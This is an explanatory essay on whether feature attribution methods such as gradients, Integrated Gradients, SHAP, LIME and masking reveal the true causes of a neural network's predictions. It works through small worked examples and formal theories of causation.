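# Can feature attribution identify the true causes of a neural network's prediction?

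## What feature attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a number for each feature of that input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a film review. The list of numbers is called an attribution. A large positive number is meant to mark a feature that pushed the model towards its output, and a negative number is meant to mark one that pushed against it. For images, people usually draw the numbers as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. A doctor could use a saliency map to see which part of an X-ray a network's diagnosis is based on.

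Dozens of feature attribution methods now exist, but knowing six is enough to follow the debate over whether attributions identify the causes of a prediction. All six are based on the same view of what a neural network is.

### The classifier as a function

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), and returns one score for each class it can recognise. A 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph becomes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually return 1,000 scores.

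Between the two lists lie layers of simple arithmetic. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with two layers is

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. Between layers, every number passes through a fixed nonlinear function φ, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. They then stay fixed, and attribution methods analyze the function that the trained network computes.

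The scores that come out of the last layer are logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10 (about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). An attribution explains a single number, so the user has to choose between the logit and the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose logits when they searched for images that a network scores highly for a given class, since a class's probability can rise only because the other classes' logits fall. Other researchers use probabilities. Below, f is whichever output the user chose.

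The last concept needed is the derivative, which measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. It is the limit of the ratio of the change in output to the change in input as the change in input shrinks towards zero. For the function x² at x = 3, increasing the input by 0.01 takes the output from 9 to 9.0601, a ratio of 6.01. With smaller steps the ratio approaches 6, which is the derivative. A function of many features has one derivative for each feature, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures the output's local sensitivity to xᵢ while the other features are held fixed. In a neural network, backpropagation, which is also used in training, efficiently computes the derivatives for all 150,528 inputs in one backward pass through the layers.

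### Six ways to score a feature

The simplest attribution is the bare list of derivatives, the input gradient:

score of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the input x

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient to find which features made a classifier give its answer for one data point. Existing techniques mostly ranked features for a whole dataset. The proposal covered classifiers in general, with drug discovery as the main application. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a slight increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability of the class, and its size shows how strongly. In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks to rank pixels by their influence on a class score. They ignored the sign, took the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three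 colour channels, and drew the result as a saliency map.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input dates from May 2016, when *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside et al., 2016) reported that it substantially improved saliency maps. The goal was to find the features that lead to a particular output. If f were linear between the actual input and zero, the product would exactly equal the decrease in output when xᵢ drops to zero. For a neural network, the product is a first-order estimate of that decrease, which assumes that the slope at x stays constant.

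That product implicitly compares the actual input with an input of all zeros. The reference input is called the baseline, written x′. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that a baseline is needed because people blame an outcome on a cause by comparing it with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence. They suggest a black image for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists other common choices, such as the average of the data or a blurred copy of the image. A baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, in which case the method averages over it.

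Shrikumar and colleagues had already used a reference input in 2016, in a method called DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, also starts from a baseline. It moves the input in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature travelled:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

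"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" introduced integrated gradients to find which pixels were responsible for the label that a network picked. With a black baseline, the method computes gradients on a series of increasingly bright copies of the photograph, between 20 and 300 of them in practice. The paper derives the method from a short list of axioms. One of these, the summation property, requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the network's output for the photograph minus its output for the baseline. Economists know the formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, a way to divide the cost of a project among the people who use it.

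SHAP also comes from a division problem. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Write v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Now reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it arrives. A feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders:

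φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values add up to f(x) minus the output expected when no feature is known, so the baseline here is a distribution of inputs. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ subsets, so software usually estimates the values from samples. Lundberg and Lee asked why a model makes a certain prediction, how the existing methods related to each other, and which to prefer. They showed that six of these methods share one additive form, and that within this form only the Shapley values meet three conditions they considered desirable.

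One of those six was LIME, from February 2016. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, were thinking of a user who has to decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it, or a whole model enough to deploy it. Their method builds a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network near one input and that people read in its place. For a photograph, LIME first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches. It makes a large number of copies of the picture with random patches greyed out and runs the network on each copy. Then it fits a linear formula g that predicts the network's output from the patches that remain, by minimising

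Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(m))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, and m lists a 1 for each patch that is present in it and a 0 for each patch that is greyed out. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The penalty Ω keeps the formula short, for instance by limiting it to ten patches. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Masking needs neither derivatives nor a surrogate. Replace part of the input, run the network again, and record how far the output falls:

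score of region R = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

To set features to chosen values and rerun the network is to perform an intervention, much as an experimenter would. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs in this way to find out whether a network really locates an object or just uses its surroundings. One of their pictures contains a Pomeranian and a ball. With the square over the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the sliding square into a search. They wanted the part of an image most responsible for the decision, so they looked for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse. Their mask gives every pixel a value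 between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and an optimiser adjusts those values to minimise

λ · (total amount deleted) + f(masked image)

where λ sets the price of deleting more. A deleted pixel becomes a constant colour, random noise or a blur. They also described the reverse search, for the smallest region that preserves the score when everything else goes.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods, including SHAP, LIME and masking, all simulate the removal of features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they summarize the results as one score.

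### The linear case

The differences can disappear on a linear function. For example, f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

The function 3x₁ − 2x₂ has derivatives 3 and −2. At the input (1, 1), gradient times input multiplies each derivative by 1, so the scores are also 3 and −2. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and it gives the same scores because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. For SHAP, unknown features are set to a baseline of zero. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding x₂ then lowers it to 1. Adding x₂ first lowers the output from 0 to −2, and adding x₁ then raises it to 1. In both orders x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −2, so these are their SHAP scores. Masking also gives 3 and −2, since setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, from 1 to −2, and setting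 x₂ to zero raises it by 2, from 1 to 3. LIME produces the same coefficients as long as its penalty lets both features into the formula, because the function it approximates is already linear.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one-feature-at-a-time masking give the same attributions on every linear model when the baseline is zero. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula multiplies each feature's coefficient by the feature's value minus its average, which gives the same result when the average is zero.

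The gradient alone gives the same result only because both features equal 1. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example where capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient consists of the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, which show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input shows how much of the final capital came from each investment. If someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 came from the first and only $10,000 from the second.

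People take the coefficients of a linear model for causes because a single coefficient supports several different causal claims. In the function 3x₁ − 2x₂, raising x₁ by any amount raises the output by three times as much, whatever the value of x₂. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 3, even if x₂ has already been set to 0. The contributions of the two features also add up to the whole output. The number 3 is correct for each of these claims, so a reader never has to say which one was meant. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a 2017 post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog by the creators of Integrated Gradients, starts from how people use linear models, which is to multiply each coefficient by its feature value to see what mattered. The post sets out to do the same for deep networks, with gradients in place of coefficients.

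Deep networks are not linear, and the scores begin to separate as soon as the function bends or its features interact. Two tiny functions are enough to show it, again with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zero:

| Function | Input gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Masking one feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
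| x² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

The curve x² has a slope of 2 at the input but an average slope of 1 between zero and the input, and attribution methods differ in which slope they use. In the product, removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so masking assigns the full output to each feature, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP split it equally between them. Sarpong and Commey use the same product to show that the baseline also matters. When it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second.

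Every entry in that table is correct, but the entries no longer measure the same property of the function. A heat map looks much the same whichever of them it displays, so for each method one has to ask what a feature's score of 3 means about the network.

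## What it would mean for an attribution to be sound

An attribution is sound when the causal claim that someone reads from it is true of the network. A score by itself is neither true nor false, so the same score can be sound under one reading and unsound under another. For example, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ for the product x₁ · x₂ when both features are 1 and the baseline is zero. Someone who reads these scores as an equal split of the output's rise from 0 to 1 is right, but someone who infers that the output would have been ½ without x₁ is wrong, because it would have been 0.

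A radiologist who sees a red patch over the left lung in an attribution map will probably think the network reported pneumonia because of what is in that patch. "Because of" can express several claims, some of which can be true while others are false, and readers seldom spell out which one they mean.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and stability

People often judge explanations by properties other than soundness. The easiest to observe is plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with faithfulness and define a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but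 unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because the judge will act on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a fraudulent explanation system to show how plausibility can be mistaken for faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Asking people to rate the explanations does not help either, since anyone who could recognise the model's real reasoning would not need an explanation. Comparing a saliency map with the region a person would have marked has a similar problem. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a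 correct map highlights the water, even though a person would mark the boat.

Faithfulness is harder to pin down than soundness because it compares an explanation with a whole reasoning process, and researchers have no agreed way to say what a network's reasoning process is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
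- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

They do not endorse the assumption of independent contributions, which they say has drawn justified criticism. An attribution can be sound without any of the three. For example, "Deleting this word would lower the score by 2" can be true even if nobody knows how the network works.

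An attribution method is stable if it gives similar inputs similar attributions. Stability does not establish faithfulness, even though one might expect a slight change to a photograph that barely affects the output to barely affect the saliency map. A method that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable and almost always wrong. Correct scores can also be unstable. The function max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of its two inputs. At (1.01, 1) its gradient is (1, 0), because only x₁ affects the output, and at (1, 1.01) its gradient is (0, 1). The inputs are nearly identical and the output is 1.01 both times, but the local sensitivities have switched, so a method that gave both inputs similar attributions would misreport them.

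### Four causal claims

The claim that a feature caused a prediction can mean at least four things:

- A slight change in the feature would move the output (local sensitivity).
- Removing the feature would change the prediction (necessity, which lawyers call the "but-for" test).
- The feature would secure the prediction whatever values the other features had (sufficiency).
- The network's computation ran through the feature on this occasion.

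Two simple functions show the difference between these claims. OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, while AND outputs 1 only if both are. When both inputs are 1, both functions output 1.

In OR, setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1 because x₂ is still 1. The same is true of x₂, so neither input is necessary. But each is sufficient, because the output is 1 whenever either input is 1. In AND, setting either input to 0 changes the output to 0, so each input is necessary. Neither is sufficient, because the other input might be 0.

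Local sensitivity depends on what the network does between 0 and 1, which the definitions of OR and AND do not specify. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) computes OR, and slight changes to the inputs around (1, 1) do not affect its output. The formula max(x₁, x₂) also computes OR, but a slight increase in either input at (1, 1) raises its output. For AND, the product x₁ · x₂ has a derivative of 1 with respect to each input at (1, 1), while a network whose output levels off just before that point has a derivative of 0.

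| Claim about x₁ when both inputs are on | OR | AND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slight change in x₁ would move the output | depends on the network | depends on the network |
| Removing x₁ would change the output | false | true |
| x₁ would secure the output whatever x₂ is | true | false |
| The computation ran through x₁ | depends on the network | true |

Scores that measure necessity should therefore be the opposite of scores that measure sufficiency. Masking one input at a time gives OR's inputs scores of 0 and 0, so anyone who reads those scores as a full list of causes has to conclude that nothing caused the output. Fong and Vedaldi's two searches also give different answers for OR, because the smallest deletion that makes the output collapse contains both inputs, while the smallest region that preserves the output contains just one. For AND, the smallest deletion contains one input and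 the smallest preserving region contains both. SHAP gives ½ and ½ for both functions, so its scores cannot show which of the two a network has computed.

A feature can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it, even when the model only compares a weighted sum to a threshold. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a classifier with three binary features that outputs yes when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three features on, the sum is 0.6. Removing x₁ lowers it to 0.2, so x₁ is necessary, but x₁ alone gives only 0.4, so no single feature is sufficient. Removing either x₂ or x₃ leaves the sum at 0.5 and the output at yes, but removing both changes the output. Tests that remove one feature at a time would therefore give x₂ and x₃ no credit, although a yes requires at least one of them.

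Photographs probably contain many cases of what philosophers call overdetermination, where any one of several causes would be enough to produce the effect. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the label "dog", covering one ear will change nothing. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that overdetermination also affects experiments inside networks, where researchers switch off one component at a time. Engineers can delete much of a trained network without hurting its performance, which shows that networks hold a lot of duplicated information. Switching off single components will therefore miss some of the causes. But Mueller adds that nobody had yet shown fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model, and that when several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still causes a measurable drop.

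### Which input the output came through

Whether the computation ran through a feature can depend on the wiring of the network, even when two networks never differ in their outputs. Here are two small networks with two hidden units each:

A: f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

B: f = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Networks A and B both compute max(x₁, x₂) for all inputs of zero or more, and so both compute OR. When both inputs are 1, network A adds a 1 from a unit that reads only x₁ and a 0 from a second unit. The second unit would have responded to x₂ if x₁ had been off, but x₁ suppressed it. In network B the roles are swapped, so the output comes through x₂ and x₁ is the backup.

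Masking and SHAP scores depend only on the outputs, so A and B receive the same scores. Anyone who reads those scores as showing which input a network used must be wrong about at least one of the two. The pair is also a counterexample to the assumption that models with the same predictions compute them in the same way.

Philosophers call this pattern preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it, but nearly everyone says that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. Mueller points out that researchers have found preemption in language models, where some components take over when others stop working.

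*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2013) gives an influential formal definition of an actual cause, first published in 2001. It describes a situation by variables and equations, much as one would describe a network by its units. A variable's value is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, the value and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, there must be some way of setting other variables so that changing the value would change the outcome, while keeping the value would preserve the outcome, even if variables on the path to the outcome return to their actual values. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

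Halpern and Pearl's example for OR is a forest in which two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would be enough to burn the forest down. To test one arsonist's match, suppose the other arsonist had not dropped theirs. The forest then burns if the first arsonist drops the match and survives otherwise, so that match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the other. Each match is also a cause in the AND version, where the fire needs both, so the original definition makes both inputs causes in OR as well as in AND.

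Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the test by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. In OR, x₂ was actually 1, and as long as it stays at 1, changing x₁ makes no difference. The output changes only if both inputs change, so the pair is the cause and each input is merely part of it, whereas in AND each input is a cause by itself. Halpern considers this distinction between the two functions an advantage of the new version, but grants that calling each input in OR a cause could also be seen as an advantage of the old one.

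The modified definition also matches intuition about network A, where x₁ is a cause of the output and x₂ is not. If we hold the suppressed unit at its actual value of 0 and switch x₁ off, the output falls to 0, so x₁ is a cause. No such test works for x₂. But this result requires treating the hidden units as variables. If we describe the network only by its inputs and output, it is just an OR, and x₁ is only part of a cause. Likewise, in Halpern's forest fire example, adding variables for whether the fire came from one source or from both turns each source from part of a cause into a cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because including such variables signals an interest in how the fire came about. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is right, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that it is useful.

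The difference between a cause and part of a cause matters more as the number of features grows. Halpern describes an election that one candidate wins 17 votes to 2. Under the original definition, each of the winner's 17 voters is a cause of the victory. Under the modified definition, the causes are groups of eight, since eight voters would have to switch sides to reverse the result. A photograph with thousands of pixels is much more like that election than like a two-input AND, and a heat map with one number per pixel cannot show which pixels belong to a group.

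Tracing a feature's influence from one unit to the next can also be misleading. Suppose an input x feeds two hidden units that each copy it, and the output is one unit minus the other. The output depends on each unit and each unit depends on x, but the output is always 0, whatever x is. Mueller illustrates the same failure with a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects such failures to be common in neural networks, because so many paths connect any two units.

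Naming a cause does not always satisfy a person who asks "why?" The second part of *Causes and Explanations* defines explanation separately, also taking into account what the person already knows. Under reasonable assumptions about that knowledge, either arsonist alone explains the fire in the OR case, but neither alone explains it in the AND case. So in these examples, an explanation is something sufficient for the fire, while the but-for test identifies what was necessary for it.

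### Causes in the network and causes in the world

All the claims so far are about the network. People who look at saliency maps often want to learn something about the world, such as whether a mark on an X-ray has anything to do with a disease. A small example from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, shows how far apart the two can be. Let the label z be either 1 or −1, and let η be random noise that has nothing to do with the label. The classifier receives two features:

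x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

x₁ is like a microphone in front of a speaker in a noisy room, and x₂ is like a second microphone that picks up only the noise. Since x₂ is independent of the label, a classifier that used only x₂ would do no better than chance. A classifier that used only x₁ would make mistakes whenever the noise was loud enough. But f = x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel the noise in another feature.

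The second feature is as real a cause of f's output as the first. If the label is −1 and the noise is 1.5, then x₁ is 0.5, x₂ is 1.5 and f is −1, which is correct. Setting x₂ to 0 changes f to 0.5, which is positive, so the classifier now gives the wrong label. The intervention shows that x₂ was necessary for the prediction, even though x₂ on its own contains no information about the label.

Wilming and colleagues analyzed several attribution methods in a more general version, where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The gradient gives x₂ a nonzero score whenever the noise is correlated at all. So do pixel flipping, which removes a feature and measures how much worse the classifier gets, and shuffling the feature's values across the dataset. An older method that uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output gives x₂ a score of exactly zero.

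Wilming and colleagues count the nonzero scores as errors because they hold that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defends this condition by arguing that people usually assume an explanation reveals something about how inputs and labels are related. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that violate the condition "suppressor attributors".

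Whether these methods are wrong depends on what the scores are meant to show. The score for x₂ should be nonzero if the aim is to show which inputs f uses, but zero if the aim is to show which inputs carry information about the label, so no single score can be right for both purposes. A scientist looking for signs of disease could waste years on a suppressor that a saliency map had highlighted, while an engineer who trusted the zero and unplugged the second microphone would break the classifier.

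When a hidden factor, called a confounder, affects both a feature and the label, the feature carries information about the label without influencing it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a watermark on 80% of a set of dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On test photographs with the same imbalance, the networks ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time. That figure dropped to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so the networks had come to rely on it. The watermark was a cause of these networks' predictions and, in the training data, evidence about the label, but adding it to a photograph does not change which animal the photograph shows.

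### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a language model that refuses harmful requests. At the lowest level, association, a researcher might ask whether some pattern of activity inside the model tends to accompany refusals. At the second, intervention, the researcher asks whether the model refuses more often after someone overwrites that activity. At the third, the counterfactual, the researcher asks whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request that it answered, had the activity been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself support claims at a higher one.

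Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a model should state the quantity that would settle it, which statisticians call the estimand, and then show evidence from the right rung of the causal ladder. Suppose a saliency map gives a high score to one word in one text, and someone concludes that the word matters to the model in general. The evidence is a derivative at a single input, but the claim requires the average effect of removing the word over a stated collection of texts. In another of their examples, researchers change a set of components, see the behaviour change, and claim to have found *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that changing those components is enough to alter the behaviour, but not that the components are necessary for it or that changing others wouldn't have the same effect.

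The mismatch seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models, and found that 53.5% of the claims they could score allowed a stronger causal reading than the evidence supported. The figure falls to 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models scored the claims and agreed with one another only moderately, so the figure is a rough guide to how researchers write. It doesn't measure how often attributions mislead, and most of the papers were not about feature attribution.

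Joshi and colleagues place saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME on the rung of association because none of these methods intervenes on the process that produced the data. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that attributions become causal only under assumptions about that process. But Joshi and colleagues also count changing a model's prompt and observing its output as an intervention, and greying out part of a photograph is the same kind of act. The two classifications are compatible if we distinguish the network from the world. Someone who masks a patch of an X-ray and reruns the network has intervened on the network's input but not on the patient, and a gradient is the limit of ever smaller interventions on that input. So these methods can provide interventional evidence about the network, but at most associational evidence about the disease.

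### What an open network leaves to choose

A defender of attribution could reply that a network is the ideal subject for causal research. An engineer can rerun a network as often as necessary, with any input and any internal unit set to any value, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's life without the smoking. Mueller makes this argument for using interventions to study networks, despite the pitfalls of doing so. The argument also covers most counterfactuals about the network. Counterfactuals about a patient are difficult because we have to work out the unobserved circumstances and hold them fixed. A network with fixed weights and no randomness has no unobserved circumstances, because its input determines everything that follows.

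The reply is correct that once someone has specified an intervention, we can calculate its effect on the network. But the person asking has to specify the intervention, and different specifications give different answers.

One choice is what to put in a feature's place. In OR and AND, "off" can only mean 0, but a region of a photograph has no natural "off" value. Another choice is whether the replacement should fit the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to define SHAP's value function. The interventional way draws the missing features from a reference distribution regardless of the known ones, while the conditional way draws only values consistent with the known ones. Suppose a network computes f = x₁, and in the data x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, with an average of 0. At the input (1, 1), the interventional scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because the network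 ignores x₂. The conditional scores are both ½, because knowing either feature reveals the other. Only the interventional scores are sound for a claim about what the network uses, but calculating them requires feeding the network inputs in which x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data.

Another choice is how much the output has to change before the prediction counts as changed. For a label, the natural criterion is that a different label wins, but for a probability or a logit someone has to set a threshold. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency* (2024) proposes scoring sets of features by the probability that they are both necessary and sufficient for a change in the prediction. The method needs a threshold for that change and a limit on how far an input can be from the original and still count as its neighbour, and the paper sets both by rules of thumb.

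The amount of calculation is also a problem. Sufficiency in OR is easy to check by hand, because two binary inputs have only four combinations. But a 224 × 224 photograph divided into 196 square patches, each either original or grey, has about 10⁵⁹. Sufficiency claims are the hardest to check, because they cover every value the rest of the image could take. Researchers can test them only on a sample of backgrounds, so the claim has to specify which backgrounds they used.

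In a photograph of a Pomeranian, Zeiler and Fergus covered the dog's face with a grey square, and the network's label changed. The fully specified claim this supports is that the face was necessary for the label "pomeranian" when the alternative was a grey square. The result doesn't show whether the face alone would have been enough. Testing that would require keeping the face and changing everything else.

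## What a gradient establishes and what it leaves open

Covering a Pomeranian's face with a grey square is a large intervention, and its result depends on the colour of the square. An input gradient also describes interventions, but they are so small that nobody has to choose a replacement. In the definition of each derivative, h is the small amount added to one feature:

∂f/∂xᵢ = lim (h → 0) [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …) − f(x)] / h

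A derivative of 3 supports the causal claim that raising the feature very slightly, with the others held fixed, raises the network's output by about three times as much. Backpropagation computes the derivative without changing the input, but anyone who doubts the result can make the change and check. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, obtained their networks' derivatives in nearly this way, by evaluating each network slightly above and slightly below the actual input.

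### How far the approximation holds

The derivatives together also predict what happens when several features change a little at once:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + h₂ · ∂f/∂x₂ + … + e(h)

Here h lists the change to each feature, and e(h) is the error of the prediction. When f is differentiable at x, the error shrinks faster than the step, meaning that e(h) divided by the length of h goes to zero as h goes to zero. For the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), the error is exactly h₁ · h₂. If both features rise by 0.01, the gradient predicts an output of 1.02 and the true output is 1.0201. If both features drop to zero, the gradient predicts −1 and the true output is 0.

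In a ReLU network the error is often exactly zero. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs 0. As long as a change to the input does not switch any unit on or off, the network W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ is the same as

f(x) = W₂DW₁x + constant

where D is a grid of ones and zeros that records which units are on. This formula is linear, and its gradient, W₂DW₁, is the same for every input with that on-off pattern. Such a set of inputs is a linear region. Inside it, the gradient predicts the effect of any change perfectly, including changes to many features at once.

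The gradient does not show where the linear region ends. The network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which computes max(x₁, x₂), has a gradient of (1, 0) at (1.01, 1). Raising x₂ by 0.01 leaves the output at 1.01, as the gradient predicts. Raising x₂ by 0.03 switches the second unit on, and the output becomes 1.03. On the boundary, the slopes on the two sides differ, so there is no derivative, and software returns one value by convention. Even inside a linear region, the gradient exactly predicts changes only in the logits, not in the probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear.

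### Flat stretches, long steps and joint changes

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU to show what goes wrong when people read a gradient as a measure of importance:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is correctly 0, because moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 doesn't change the output. But moving x to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. Since x is the network's only input, it is wrong to read the score of 0 as meaning that x played no part. Researchers call this problem saturation. To avoid it, Sundararajan and colleagues adopted the axiom that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

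Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because 2 × 0 is still 0. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about images of handwritten digits. Gradient times input gives clearer maps than the gradient alone because it fades pixels whose values are near the zero baseline, but it still gives zero attribution to any feature whose derivative is zero.

Saturation can make a gradient miss the strongest evidence. If a dog's face has already pushed a class score to its ceiling, showing slightly more or less of the face doesn't change the score. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which proposes averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, mentions this as one reason to doubt that raw gradients measure importance. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes a photograph of a camera in which most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera, and still did after the researchers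 ablated part of the image. But the output may really have been most sensitive to those background pixels, in which case the map was accurate and the viewer's expectation was wrong. *SmoothGrad* also lists, as one possible reason gradient maps look noisy, that they describe the network faithfully.

A large change in an input can even move the output in the opposite direction from a small one. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags values far from zero in either direction, as a health model might flag both low and high blood pressure. Its output is the logistic function of x², which falls from 0.56 at x = −0.5 to 0.50 at x = 0, then rises to 0.73 at x = 1. The derivative at −0.5 is about −0.25, so a slight increase in x lowers the output. Extending that slope to x = 1 would give an output of 0.19 instead of 0.73.

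A gradient can mispredict the effect of changing several inputs together, partly because inputs interact. The OR network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) has a gradient of (0, 0) when both inputs are 1, although removing both takes the output to 0. Capturing interactions requires scores for pairs of features, which Potyka and colleagues suggest taking from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. When the inputs to the product x₁ · x₂ change by h₁ and h₂, the Hessian supplies the h₁ · h₂ term that the gradient misses. But the 150,528 numbers in a photograph form about 11 billion pairs, too many for a person to read as a map. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the gradient-based methods they compared gives scores that match the effect of removing every possible group of features, unless the model behaves linearly.

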